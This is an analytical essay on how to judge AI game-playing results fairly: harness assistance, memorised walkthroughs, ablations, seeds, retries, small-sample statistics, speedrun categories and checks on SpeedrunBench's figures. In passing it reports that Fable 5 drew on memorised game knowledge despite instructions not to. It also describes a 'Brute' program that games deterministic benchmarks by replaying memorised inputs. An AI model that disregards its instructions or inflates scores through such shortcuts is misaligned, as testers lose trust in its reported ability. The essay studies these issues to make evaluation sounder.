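
| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (standard harness) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (provider's features) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

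Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap between the standard harness and the provider's features, even without giving the model its earlier reasoning. Removing the one sentence in the instructions that invites the model to take notes lowered the score by 27 points. With that sentence removed, sending the earlier reasoning back raised the score by 36 points.

The benefit of summarising is better supported, because the score rose in all four games. The figure for sending back the reasoning depends heavily on one run. Lencevicius changed a limit on the length of summaries, then replaced a run that had scored 71 with one that scored 18. With the earlier run, sending back the reasoning accounts for 35% of the gap instead of 57%. Elsewhere, two runs of the same game with the same harness scored 58 and 18. He also chose games in which the provider's features were known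 to help, so the gap across all games may be smaller.

### Help with seeing and help with playing

Developers usually defend the help they give agents by arguing that it supplies something people already have. Julian Togelius says in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that a language model's first difficulty is understanding what it sees. The three models in *Research Notes* usually began Pokémon Red by mistaking the bed or a plant in the first room for the stairs, walking to it, and then spending 50 to 70 actions searching. They tried to walk through walls even when every wall was marked in red. Without the current town's name from the game's memory, they made up a location and acted on it. A test without such help would mostly have measured how well models interpret pixel art.

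The objection to a harness is that it can end up playing the game for the model. In qingze's view, testing a model with a thick harness measures the engineer and the model together. Much of playing a Pokémon game is finding the way, so a route planner does part of the model's task.

Both arguments are right about some kinds of help, but it can be hard to tell whether a model needs help with seeing or with thinking. In Victory Road, the player must push boulders onto switches in the floor. Claude Opus 4.6 was stuck there for months, and *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* attributes this to the model's inability to see the switches. A commenter who had watched the run disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 had noticed the odd-looking tile and considered that it might be a switch, but often dismissed it as decoration. If the commenter is right, a label reading "switch" would have solved part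 of the puzzle for the model, whereas a mark showing only that the tile looked different would have been closer to help with seeing.

Zhang's text map is another borderline case. He argues that people build a map in their heads as they play, and that language models at the time could not. This is a good reason to give a model the map when testing whether it can plan a journey or win battles, but not when testing whether it can explore, because remembering the layout is part of exploring and people differ in how well they do it.

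A tester can check whether the help contains only what a person could read off the screen at that moment. If so, it only helps the agent see the game, and it need not count against a claim about planning. Help that reveals hidden information, recommends routes or chooses goals makes some of the player's decisions, so the result describes the agent and the help together.

Giving agents help with reading the screen has also become harder to justify. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 finished FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra data about the game. Anthropic did not publish the step count, cost or number of attempts. qingze built a similar harness that gave Fable 5 only screenshots, buttons, summaries and its own notes, and the model earned the first badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40. This result supports Anthropic's claim only for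 the start of the game.

Labels such as "vision-only" also need checking. Of nine open-source Pokémon harnesses that qingze examined, only one showed the model nothing but screenshots. Some that claimed to do so also inserted coordinates from the game's memory.

### What the agent already knew

Language models' training data also includes walkthroughs of popular games, so an agent may be able to predict what comes next even when the harness provides no guide. Early in the FireRed run, Fable 5 wrote down which town to visit, whom to talk to and that it had to collect Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before it received the item. qingze's instructions had told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games.

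Karten and colleagues argue that knowledge of the game from training inflates results less than it would on a quiz, because a model still has to turn it into thousands of correct moves. The models they tested without a harness made almost no progress, despite having been trained on text about the game. But this knowledge helps a model more if the model can act on it.

qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, tried to measure how much more. The same model, with the same harness and the same limit of 2,000 turns, played a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026 for which it probably had no guide. In FireRed, Fable 5 had earned the first badge and gone beyond it, covering what takes a person about 2.5 to 3 hours. In the new game, it reached the middle of the first mission, which takes a person 40 to 60 minutes. It also produced 80% more text, most of it presumably reasoning, and the run cost $113 instead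 of $73. At one point it walked past a building that it needed later, and when a quest sent it there, it could not find the way back.

This suggests that memorised guides made Fable 5 about three times as productive, but the new game also had harder maps, as qingze acknowledges, and there was only one run of each. Next, qingze plans to test a version of FireRed with a rearranged map, so that the pictures and rules stay familiar but the remembered routes are wrong.

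A fair human baseline for a language model on FireRed would be people who have played the game before or have a guide open. A comparison with first-time players would favor the model, because those players have to explore the game. To avoid this problem, the tester needs a game that nobody has written about.

Trained agents have a different advantage in the amount of practice they get. According to HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours*, a company blog post relaying a TechCrunch interview, Peter Whidden's agent had played Pokémon Red for more than 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break. Karten and colleagues trained their strongest battle agents on 18 million battles, which would take a person playing ten a day about 4,900 years. These battle agents are competitive with top human players, though not yet better than all of them. After so much practice, a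 win is not evidence of fast learning.

### Removing a tool and running again

The most direct way to find out what a tool contributes is to remove it, along with any instructions to use it, and run the agent again with everything else unchanged. A model still instructed to use a missing route planner will waste turns looking for it, and the tester will overestimate how much the planner helped.

Removing one tool at a time can also mislead. Suppose an agent with a map and a route planner reaches 80% of its milestones. Without the map it reaches 76%, without the planner 74%, and without either of them 20%. Removing one tool lowers the result by only a few points, but removing both lowers it by 60, because either tool can largely replace the other. The tester should therefore also try removing both, or start with a bare harness and add one tool at a time. A similar dependence may exist in Lencevicius's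 table, where inviting the agent to take notes added 27 points when the harness summarised old turns. The study did not measure the effect of the invitation when the harness dropped old turns.

One run of each version is rarely enough to compare them, since identical set-ups scored 58 and 18. A long game is usually too expensive to repeat in full, so it makes sense to test on a shorter stretch. At qingze's price of about $65 to reach the first badge, ten runs with a tool and ten without would cost about $1,300.

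The tester can also keep the harness and replace the model. In Jev's case, a program with the same guide, route planner and coach could pick at random from the same lists. If the program also finished the game, Jev's choices would at most have made the run faster. If it got stuck at the first gym, Jev's choices mattered, and the number of badges Jev and the program each earned would give a rough idea of how much.

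If a tool turns out to matter, the tester can also give it to people. Timing one group of human players with the route planner and another without it would show how much the planner speeds people up, and the tester could then compare the agent's time with that of the group that had the planner.

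## Randomness, repeated attempts and the number of games

Two identical set-ups scored 58 and 18 on the same ARC-AGI-3 game. The difference came from the language model, which can choose different moves in the same situation. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, so the same inputs always lead to the same result. Many other games add randomness by shuffling cards or generating maps. A result therefore depends on skill, luck and the number of attempts, and readers can't separate these effects from a single score.

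### Memorising a game that never changes

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the emulator researchers use, almost every game starts in the same state and runs the same way for the same inputs. An agent can therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence of inputs and repeating it, without using the picture. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) with a program they call the Brute. It stores the sequences it has tried and the points they earned, replays the best one so far, and occasionally changes an input at random to look for a better sequence. In an earlier test, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

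Their remedy is *sticky actions*. At every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the player's new input and repeating the previous one. If the player keeps pressing the new button, it takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time, and later 6% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or less than 6 milliseconds, which would hardly bother a person. But if a memorised sequence contains ten inputs that must each land on an exact frame, the chance that all ten do is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%.

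The team trained the Brute and DQN, the agent that learned from the screen image, with and without sticky actions. These are the average scores late in training:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
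| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic version, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost 96% of its points in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN's score fell by 11% in Asterix and barely changed in the other games. A third method, which also learned from the picture, lost up to 19%, so sticky actions can also lower the scores of agents that learn this way. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents software for running such experiments, found that sticky actions usually lower scores but leave the better of two agents ahead, so they are safe for ranking agents. An agent that played with sticky actions is at a slight disadvantage when compared with a person who played without them.

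Randomising only the start of the game gives weaker protection. The DQN evaluation began each test episode with a random number of idle frames, but this has no effect in Freeway, and everything after the start remains deterministic, so programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some inputs with random ones is too harsh in games such as Q\*bert, where one wrong hop off the pyramid loses a life. With sticky actions, a player who sees the danger can let go of the stick and will usually stop in time.

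Memorising a level is not cheating, and people do it too. A memorised run is evidence that the agent found a winning sequence, but not that it can respond to what it sees.

### Seeds

Most newer games have random events, which they compute from a seed. A tester can give every player the same seed, draw a new one for each game, or look through many seeds and pick one.

Giving every player the same seed removes the luck of getting an easier world, but not the luck in the players' own choices, and players who try repeatedly can learn that world. One online *Leaderboard* for the dungeon game Rogue runs every agent five times on seed 0 and lists the most gold it collected in any one run. Rog-O-Matic, a program written specially for Rogue that is slightly better than a human expert, collected 923. The best of the small language models listed collected 23, and several others collected 5. Luck cannot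 explain the gap between 923 and 23, but a single find in one of five tries might explain the gap between 23 and 5.

New random seeds are better for measuring how well an agent usually plays. Giving both sides the same set of new seeds also cancels some of the luck. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) compares two versions of an agent this way on a card game in which the player climbs a tower, fighting with a deck of cards and adding to it along the way. Both versions fought in the same way but used different programs for other decisions, such as which cards to take. The first version won 96 games and the second won 24. Exactly one version won on 108 of the seeds, and on 90 of those it was the first. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of those 108 games, and the first would win 90 or more of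 them less than once in ten billion tries.

Developers should also test on seeds they did not use while building the agent, since a harness can become fitted to particular maps. *AlphaDefect* (2026), a paper on another agent for the same game, cites a project that improved its harness by studying human play. On held-out seeds, the average floor that project's agent reached rose from 18.17 to 28.83.

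Picking a seed after scouting can make a game much easier. In Minecraft, someone could generate hundreds of worlds and keep one with iron and food next to the starting point. The comparison is fair if both sides play that world with the same knowledge of it, but not if the human time comes from a random world.

A reported seed also needs the game's version number, because an update can change what the game does with the seed. Serin (2026) reports in *Slay the Spire 2 update fixes RNG* that a June 2026 update repaired faults in the game's random numbers. Win rates from before and after that update may not be comparable.

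### Retries, save states and records

If an agent has probability p of finishing a game in one run, the chance that it finishes at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that has a 5% chance of finishing a game has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of finishing at least once in 20 independent runs. Its developers will therefore probably get a video of a successful run if they keep trying, even though the agent nearly always fails. "The agent finished the game" would be true, but most readers would take it to mean that the agent can usually finish.

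Save states have an even larger effect. Suppose a game has ten sections, and an agent gets through each one 80% of the time. Its chance of getting through all ten in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If it has to start over after every failure, it will play about 42 sections on average before it finishes. If it can reload at the start of the section it failed, it will need only 12.5. The finished run may look the same in both cases, especially if the developers cut out the failures.

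Human records benefit from repetition too. Suppose a speedrunner's times average 60 minutes and two thirds of them fall between 55 and 65. If the times follow a bell curve and the player never improves, the fastest of 10 runs will take about 52 minutes on average, the fastest of 100 about 47.5, and the fastest of 1,000 about 44. An agent that takes 50 minutes in its only run is ten minutes faster than this player's average but six minutes slower than the player's expected record after 1,000 runs. The agent may well be the better player, even though a comparison with the record alone would suggest the opposite.

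A report should compare the agent's best run with the best human run, and the agent's average with a human average or median. It should also state the number of attempts on both sides. If the human record comes from thousands of runs and the agent had only five, comparing their fastest runs puts the agent at a disadvantage, and the report should mention this. If the agent's average beats the human record, the report can safely claim that the agent did better, because comparing an average with a record favours the human.

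Selection also distorts results when developers choose among versions of an agent. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each wins half its games. If each plays 20 games, the luckiest will probably win 13 or 14, and its developers may report a win rate of 65% or 70%. Machado and colleagues make the same point about the best score an agent reaches during training, and recommend measuring the chosen version again in new games. Another solution is to average all the versions instead of choosing one. In *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), each language model writes five separate programs to play StarCraft, and the model's rating is the average of all five.

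The number of attempts matters less when the result is a solution that anyone can run again. TIS-100 is a puzzle game about writing tiny programs, which players try to make as fast and short as possible. In Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), 16 language models had one scored attempt each at 55 puzzles, without access to the leaderboard that players had built up over a decade. On 18 of the puzzles, the models found programs with better trade-offs between speed and size than any on the leaderboard, including three outright speed records. Those programs are better however many attempts the models or players made, and the number of attempts matters only to a claim about how efficiently the models found them. Players then improved on most of the models' programs within days.

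### How much a few games can show

Even when the tester reports every game, a small number of games leaves the true win rate uncertain. An agent that wins its only game might win every time or might have been lucky. A common way to express this is to ask how low the true rate could be if a result at least this good still had a 5% chance of happening. For n wins in n games, the answer is the rate p for which pⁿ = 0.05:

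| Result | Lowest win rate compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 win in 1 game | 5% |
| 3 in 3 | 37% |
| 10 in 10 | 74% |
| 20 in 20 | 86% |
| 59 in 59 | 95% |

GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game, on its third attempt. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) says he believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. He published all three runs and notes that the first also came close, which the count of wins leaves out. Kenny claims only that the win happened. One or more wins in three attempts is compatible with a true win rate as low as 1.7%, so nobody can yet tell whether Astra would win one game in two or one in fifty.

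The same method works for losses. In the paper on Slay the Spire 2, Astra lost all 11 games it played through a text interface. If its true win rate were 24%, it would lose 11 in a row 5% of the time, so the rate is probably below 24%. Each game took a median of 395 decisions and 2.2 hours of model time, so testers rarely run hundreds of games.

When testing is this expensive, the tester may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good. If two equally good players can play up to ten games, and one can end the match whenever they are ahead, that player will finish ahead 75% of the time. The Slay the Spire 2 team avoided this by fixing its stopping points in advance. It would stop with a low verdict after no wins in 10 games, one win in 15 or two wins in 19, and with a high verdict after three wins with at most two losses, or four wins with at most six losses.

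### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. If they had been equally strong, with half of all games drawn, each would have won a six-game match about 39% of the time, and about 23% of matches would have been tied. The match is therefore very weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player. A 35–25 win over 60 games, at the same scoring rate, would have been stronger evidence, because an equal player would do that well only about 4% of the time.

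The year before, Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of the machine 4–2. Adding the two matches gives him 6½ points out of 12, but that total combines results against two different opponents, because IBM had changed the machine in between.

The 1997 match had too few games to support the claim that machines had overtaken people at chess. It did settle who won, and it showed that a machine could hold its own against the champion under tournament rules, which was news. Short matches also decide championships between people, where the public wants to know who won and accepts that the winner might have been lucky.

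Kasparov complained that he had not been able to study Deep Blue's earlier games. His own games were public, and Deep Blue's team had prepared most thoroughly for the openings it expected him to play. Canaan and colleagues quote the team's later statement that none of this special preparation came up in the match. That answers the suspicion that the preparation won the match, but Kasparov still had no chance to look for weaknesses beforehand, and six games gave him little time to find them during play. Two human champions would normally know each other's games, so his request to see Deep Blue's was reasonable. IBM could have met it by releasing a set of games played by the final version.

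We cannot know whether this would have changed the result. Showing a program's games to opponents does no harm if the program has no exploitable weakness, but a program that makes the same mistake in the same kind of position could lose badly to a prepared opponent.

### OpenAI Five and opponents who adapt

OpenAI Five provides better evidence on this point because many people played against it. After the Dota 2 agent beat the world champion team in a show match in April 2019, OpenAI let the public play with and against it for four days. The agent won 99.4% of the competitive games, but one team beat it ten times in a row.

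If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning, the probability of ten wins in a row would be about 6 in 10²³, so luck cannot explain the team's streak. The team was either far stronger than the usual opponents or had found a way of playing that the agent could not handle. AI researcher Mike Cook had warned that an earlier version might fail in situations that never came up while it trained against itself, such as unusual combinations of characters.

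The 99.4% is still a correct average over the people who played, most of whom had probably faced the agent only a few times. The calculations in the table above assume that the next game will be like the previous ones, which is roughly true of a puzzle but false of an opponent who is learning. AlphaStar's ten wins out of ten against two StarCraft professionals, for instance, are compatible with a true win rate of 74% against those two players at that time. They put no limit on how often a player who had studied the agent for a month would win.

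A tester who wants to claim that an agent is unbeatable, or even reliably better than experts, should give some opponents time to look for weaknesses and pay them for any they find. The report should give the results of the most successful opponent as well as the average. The capture-the-flag study did part of this by having some testers search for weak points.

### SpireClimb

SpireClimb, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, measures win rates in the original Slay the Spire, where chance affects every run. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that language models could barely beat the game months earlier and now win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting. The models play by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the results by difficulty:

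| | Original, base difficulty | Original, hardest | Sequel, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimated) | no figure | 85% | 95% |

Difficulty changes the result more than anything else. Astra's 98% win rate shows impressive reliability, but there is no human figure to compare it with, and the best players would presumably win nearly every run at that setting too. At the hardest setting, the gap between them is large. The human figures are also win rates, so the comparison is between Astra's typical results and those of the very best players.

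The smaller the gap between two win rates, the more runs are needed to confirm it. Mantell and Stewart's newsletter gives percentages but not the number of runs or how the seeds were chosen. Even with only 20 runs, the human lead at the hardest setting would hold up, because a 17% win rate would be three or four wins and the human rate of 85% would be 17. The gap between the top two models is much smaller, with GPT-6.1 Sol winning 20% of runs and Astra 17%. With 100 runs each, the margin of error on that difference would be about 11 percentage points, and reducing it to three points would take roughly 1,300 runs each.

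Epoch AI added the sequel to check whether the models were relying on what they had read about a game that is nearly a decade old. Astra did better on the sequel, which suggests that memorised advice doesn't fully explain its results. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, and people also win more often there, so comparing the two columns can't show how much prior knowledge helps. Measuring that would take a version of the original with unfamiliar cards and the same difficulty.

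The set-up also matters. Astra lost 11 straight games in the sequel, where it had text instead of screenshots, a short memory and no wiki. An agent with a true win rate of 35% would lose 11 games in a row less than 1% of the time, so if both tests used the same difficulty, chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

A program trained only on this game comes much closer to the best people. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes one that learned the original from 13.8 million games played on a desktop computer. It won 90 of 100 runs with one character, the Ironclad, at the hardest setting. 8e9f published all 100 runs and states that the program does not know the seed, which would have let it predict the cards it was about to draw. Ninety wins in 100 is compatible with a true win rate between about 82% and 95%. A player who wins 85% of the time would win at least 90 runs in about one of every ten sets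 of 100, so the result does not establish that Amber Eye is better than the top players.

The agent's longest winning streak was 19 games. A player with a 90% win rate has about an 80% chance of a streak at least that long somewhere in 100 games, so the streak adds almost no information beyond the win rate. Comparing it with a person's longest streak would be fair only if the person's streak also came from about 100 games.

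## Real-time runs and runs edited frame by frame

Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, dealt with unequal conditions long before language models played games. A person who plays live has little chance against someone who plays the same level in slow motion and can undo every mistake. Speedrunners accept both kinds of run but keep separate records for them.

In a *real-time run*, a person plays from start to finish without stopping the game. The main records on speedrun.com, which ranks players of thousands of games, are real-time runs. In a *tool-assisted run*, an emulator plays back a sequence of inputs that the run's author built with slow motion, save states and editing. The site TASVideos judges and publishes these.

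Real-time players also try to keep the equipment equal. Walker (2026), in *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunners Are 0.1 Seconds Away From Perfection*, reports that the Brazilian player LeKukie lost a world record in The Lost Levels, another Mario game. The Brazilian version of the NES, Nintendo's 1980s console, had turned out to run slightly slower than other versions. Other players then sent him a standard console.

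### Making a tool-assisted run

Suppose Mario has to jump over a pit and land as early as possible. The run's author plays up to the pit in an emulator, stores a save state, and then advances the game one frame at a time. Pressing jump on one frame gets Mario across in 40 frames. The author reloads the state, presses jump a frame later, and Mario gets across in 39. After trying other timings and button combinations, the author keeps the fastest and moves on to the next obstacle. Each time the author reloads and records again, the emulator counts one *rerecord*.

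The result is a file that lists which buttons are pressed on each frame. The author can also edit this file, but an early change may alter everything after it, so that an enemy is somewhere else when Mario arrives and the later inputs no longer work. When the file is finished, the emulator plays it from the moment the console switches on, without pauses or reloads.

The rerecord count is a poor measure of effort. *Submission #2964* (HappyLee, 2010) finishes Super Mario Bros. in 17,868 frames with 9,739 rerecords. *Submission #471* (pom, 2004) lists 17,976 frames and a single rerecord, but pom made 80% of that run by editing the file, which presumably did not add to the count.

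TASVideos lets authors use save states while making a run, but the finished run normally can't start from one. Judges must be able to reproduce the run on an official release of an accepted emulator. The run has to finish the whole game, and it can't use cheat codes that alter the game's memory or tricks that work only because of a fault in the emulator. If it aims for speed, it must also match or beat every known record, including those of real-time players, except where emulation makes that impossible.

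### The limit in Super Mario Bros.

The best-known record in Super Mario Bros. is for finishing the game by any route, including warps that skip most of the levels. On the real-time clock, HappyLee's tool-assisted run is about 16 frames faster than the human record of 4:54.299, although its listed time is 4:57.31. The listed time is longer because TASVideos starts timing when the console switches on, and real-time players start later. Speed Demos Archive's *Super Mario Bros./Any% Strategy* converts HappyLee's time to 4:54.03 on the real-time clock.

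HappyLee's run also presses left and right at the same time, which makes Mario speed up faster. A person can't do this on a normal NES controller, and real-time rules forbid it. Some authors therefore make tool-assisted runs under real-time rules, and Kotaku Australia describes one of these as a theoretical best time for human players. GameSkinny's *Speedrunner Niftski recently set the Super Mario Bros Any% record of 4:54.948* gives this limit as 4:54.265. On the real-time clock, the records compare with it as follows:

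| Run | Time | Frames from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Niftski, earlier record | 4:54.948 | 41 behind |
| LeKukie, June 2026 | 4:54.365 | 6 behind |
| Niftski, 14 August 2026 | 4:54.332 | 4 behind |
| Niftski, Halloween 2026 | 4:54.299 | 2 behind |
| Limit under real-time rules | 4:54.265 | 0 |
| HappyLee, pressing left and right together | 4:54.03 | 14 ahead |

TechSpot's *We're just four frames away from the perfect Super Mario Bros. speedrun* (2026) reports the August record, and GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros speedrunner accidentally sets a world record* reports the latest. Niftski set the latest record while doing a Mario impression in a hat and fake moustache, because supporters had donated $1,000 for the impression.

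In most levels, the game moves on to the next one only at fixed moments 21 frames apart, so finishing five frames earlier may save nothing. The last level has no such wait, so every frame saved there shortens the run. Players can therefore count the remaining frames exactly. When 41 remained, GameSkinny expected players to save 21 in level 4-2 and the rest through small gains in the last level. Niftski had needed six months of on-and-off practice to do the 4-2 trick once.

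By August 2026, according to Walker, players had completed the last level perfectly hundreds of times in practice, and LeKukie had played from 4-2 to the end without losing a frame. Players still had to do everything in one run. Someone making a tool-assisted run doesn't face that difficulty, because they have to get each passage right only once.

Players can use the tool-assisted time to estimate how much they could still improve. It proves that the game can be finished that fast, but not that nothing faster is possible. The estimate is probably good, since many people have tried to beat HappyLee's run. When a later run tied it (SMBistic, *Submission #7110*), the judge rejected it for not being faster and mentioned the very large number of Super Mario Bros. submissions the site receives. Still, Speed Demos Archive lists an older limit of 4:54.28 under real-time rules, so the limit has fallen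 by about a frame since.

A new glitch could lower it further. Kotaku reported that in 2026, after 40 years of play, the community found a way to make the game run code that the player enters. A tool-assisted run by threecreepio and others uses the glitch and has worked on an original console, but it is slower than the standard route.

Limits based on guesses about human ability have held up much worse. When the human record was 4:57.42, HappyLee also made a "human theory" run of 4:57.07. Niftski is now almost 2.8 seconds faster than that. According to Motherboard, people improved partly by learning techniques from tool-assisted runs that almost everybody had thought too precise for humans.

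### Which category an agent belongs in

The two categories depend on how the player produces the inputs, so they also help classify agents. Lumine 2's run through Cyberpunk 2077 resembles a real-time run. An agent that edits and replays a file of inputs works like a person making a tool-assisted run. A language model that plays a game once, with the game paused while it chooses each action, fits neither category. It has unlimited time for each decision, as in a tool-assisted run, but it can't undo a decision.

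As of April 2026, TASVideos' log of rule changes had no entry about AI agents, and its latest entry was from August 2023. Most of the site's rules would apply unchanged to an agent's input file, since a judge can play back the file whoever wrote it. The rule that a submission should be the author's own work is less clear. Someone who asks a model to write the inputs might or might not count as the author, and the site will presumably have to decide once such a run is good enough to publish.

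### SpeedrunBench: playing and editing

*SpeedrunBench*, by researchers at Patronus AI and two universities, tests both ways of playing on nine games. Most goals are short, such as finishing the first level of a platform game, completing a race track or earning the first badge in Pokémon.

In the *online* setting, the agent sees the screen and chooses one or a few inputs at a time. It isn't clear whether the game pauses while the model chooses. The researchers write that the agent acts while the game runs, but they also define the game so that each action advances it by one frame, which implies that it pauses between actions.

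The Pokémon results suggest that the game waits while the model responds. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames to earn the first badge, about four times the human record. LiveCraft's models needed at least 14 seconds (about 840 frames) per call. At that speed, Opus 5 could have made at most about 190 calls in 160,021 frames, but Fable 5 needed 1,785 turns to earn the first badge in FireRed. If the game did wait, Opus 5 would take much more than four times as long as the record holder in a game that kept running.

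The reference time may also be a little easy to beat. It comes from the opening of a full-game run that took 1 hour 43 minutes 40 seconds. A player racing only to the first badge might be faster.

In the *offline* settings, the agent submits a complete list of inputs, and the software plays it back. The agent then learns whether the run reached the goal and in how many frames, or how far it got if it failed. It can revise the list for up to 200 rounds in most of the tests, without having to see the game. The agent starts from scratch in one version and from a slow run that works in the other.

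The researchers also tested the second version with up to 200 trial playbacks in each round. These are the fastest results from any model on two short levels, in frames:

| Level | Slow run provided | From scratch | From the slow run | From the slow run, with trial playbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperTux, first level | 9,498 | 1,918 | 8,412 | 1,847 |
| Super Mario Land, first level | 6,017 | 2,835 | 5,145 | 2,314 |

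Without trial playbacks, starting from a working run was a disadvantage. The agents mostly made small changes to that run, and none of the seven models on SuperTux improved it by more than 12%. This may be because a bold change usually breaks a run, and with one playback per round the agent had few chances to repair it. With trial playbacks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 9,428 frames to 1,847.

### Checking the reference times

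All the reference times in *SpeedrunBench* are human real-time records from speedrun.com. *SpeedrunBench* describes its offline settings as imitating how people speedrun, by playing a game over and over for decades. That is a fair description of practice, but a person then has to perform the whole run live, whereas the agent's best list of inputs plays back perfectly every time. An agent that edits a list of inputs is making a tool-assisted run, so the right reference is the best tool-assisted run with the same starting point, goal and permitted tricks.

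The amount of trial and error is also closer to tool-assisted play. On a Super Mario Land level that takes the record holder less than 40 seconds, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the human record after about 220,000 playbacks over 114 hours. HappyLee needed 9,739 rerecords for a whole game, although a person watching the screen probably learns more from each attempt.

The choice of reference matters more in some games than in others. In Super Mario Bros., the human record is within two frames, or about 0.01%, of the limit, so either reference would give nearly the same result. Far fewer people presumably compete for the record in SuperTux, a free game in the style of Mario, so a tool-assisted run might be much faster than the human record. An agent could then beat the human record and still be far from the limit. A tester who has no tool-assisted run could ask an experienced author to make one.

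The main finding, that no agent reached a human record, holds despite this problem because the agents fell short even under easier conditions. Comparisons between models also hold, since all the models faced the same rules. The agents do "approach human world records" in simple platform games, as claimed, but those results show how well they can edit a run and tell us little about how well they can play one.

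Some of the percentages need correcting or explaining before anyone quotes them:

- **SuperTux.** The researchers put the best run from scratch at 118% of the record time. The record is 26.98 seconds, and 1,918 frames is 118% of that at 60 frames a second. But they also describe 1,847 frames as within 7% of the record and about two seconds slower, which fits 64 frames a second. At that rate, the run from scratch is at 111%.
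- **Pokémon.** Every model's best offline result is near 395% of the record. They all started from Opus 5's online run, which was already at that level, and none improved it by more than 1%. The figure therefore mostly describes one run by Opus 5.
- **SuperTuxKart.** The models' times of 165 to 168 seconds appear as 256% to 261% of the record. The record cited is 129 seconds, which would make them about 130%. The larger figures would make sense if the record covers two laps and the agents drove one.
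- **Mario Kart 64.** The human record uses a shortcut that skips most of the track, and none of the models used it.

Overall, the best agent is more than twice as slow as the human records, but that average combines these figures with the others, so it does not reliably measure how well agents edit runs.

In one experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol an 18,834-frame tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros. from 2003, which they call near-optimal. After 200 rounds, the model had saved three frames. HappyLee's run is 966 frames, or about 16 seconds, shorter than the 2003 run. The model could therefore improve a good run slightly, but it missed nearly all of the savings that people had already found. In a second experiment, merging two other tool-assisted runs produced a run 26 frames shorter than the faster one. The researchers don't give the length of either original run, so it is unclear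 how close the result came to the best known time.

### Free games as a test of prior knowledge

*SpeedrunBench* pairs famous games with free, open-source ones of the same kind, such as Mario with SuperTux and Pokémon with Tuxemon, to measure how much models benefit from what they have read about the famous games. Models have probably read much less about the free ones.

Ten models edited working runs of both Pokémon and Tuxemon. On Pokémon, every model improved the run, but none by more than 1%. On Tuxemon, GLM 5.3 improved the run by 6.9% and Grok 4.6 by 5.9%, while four of the ten models never submitted a run that reached the first gym. Models that did well on one game did not tend to do well on the other. The rank correlation between the two games was −0.18, where 1 means the models ranked in the same order and −1 means the order was reversed. The researchers conclude that results on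 a popular game don't predict performance on an unfamiliar one, and consider this consistent with models having read about the popular game.

With ten models, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.65 or below about -0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The ranking on Pokémon also depends on differences of less than 1%, so it may be mostly noise. The starting runs were not equally good, and a run with more wasted time is easier to improve. The failures on Tuxemon are better evidence that unfamiliar games are harder, but they could also come from other differences between the two games.

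There is no sign that familiarity helped on the platform games. Working from scratch, the best model's time was about 11% above the human record on SuperTux and about 26% above it on Super Mario Land, the more famous game. This comparison has the same weakness as the others, because the SuperTux record may be easier to approach. The rearranged version of FireRed that qingze plans to test would be a cleaner comparison.

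## Proving that a run took place as reported

A judge can verify a tool-assisted run by playing back its input file and watching the game finish. Most other results, human or machine, are published as a number, a video or a press release, so an outsider has to find out whether the run happened, whether the game was an unmodified copy, and whether the player had undisclosed help.

### Kinds of evidence

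The table lists the usual kinds of evidence, roughly from the weakest and cheapest to the strongest and most expensive.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score or photo | A screen once showed that number | How the number got there | Almost none |
| Edited video | The player reached the moments in the video | Failures, restarts and help between the cuts | Low |
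| Continuous video | The run had no cuts | Modified game files, tools off screen, earlier attempts | Hours of viewing |
| Server log, or log of the game's state | What happened in the game, and when | Whether someone altered the log or the game | Some programming beforehand |
| Input log that replays the run | These inputs give this result on a clean copy | Who chose the inputs, and after how many tries | Low if the game is deterministic |
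| Playback on original hardware | The result does not depend on an emulator's faults | Who chose the inputs, and after how many tries | Special equipment |
| Rerun by outsiders | The agent can do it without its developers | Whether the original run went as reported | Highest |

A continuous video is much more useful if it shows both the game's clock and a real one, because viewers can then spot a loaded save when the game's clock jumps backwards and a cut when the real clock jumps forwards.

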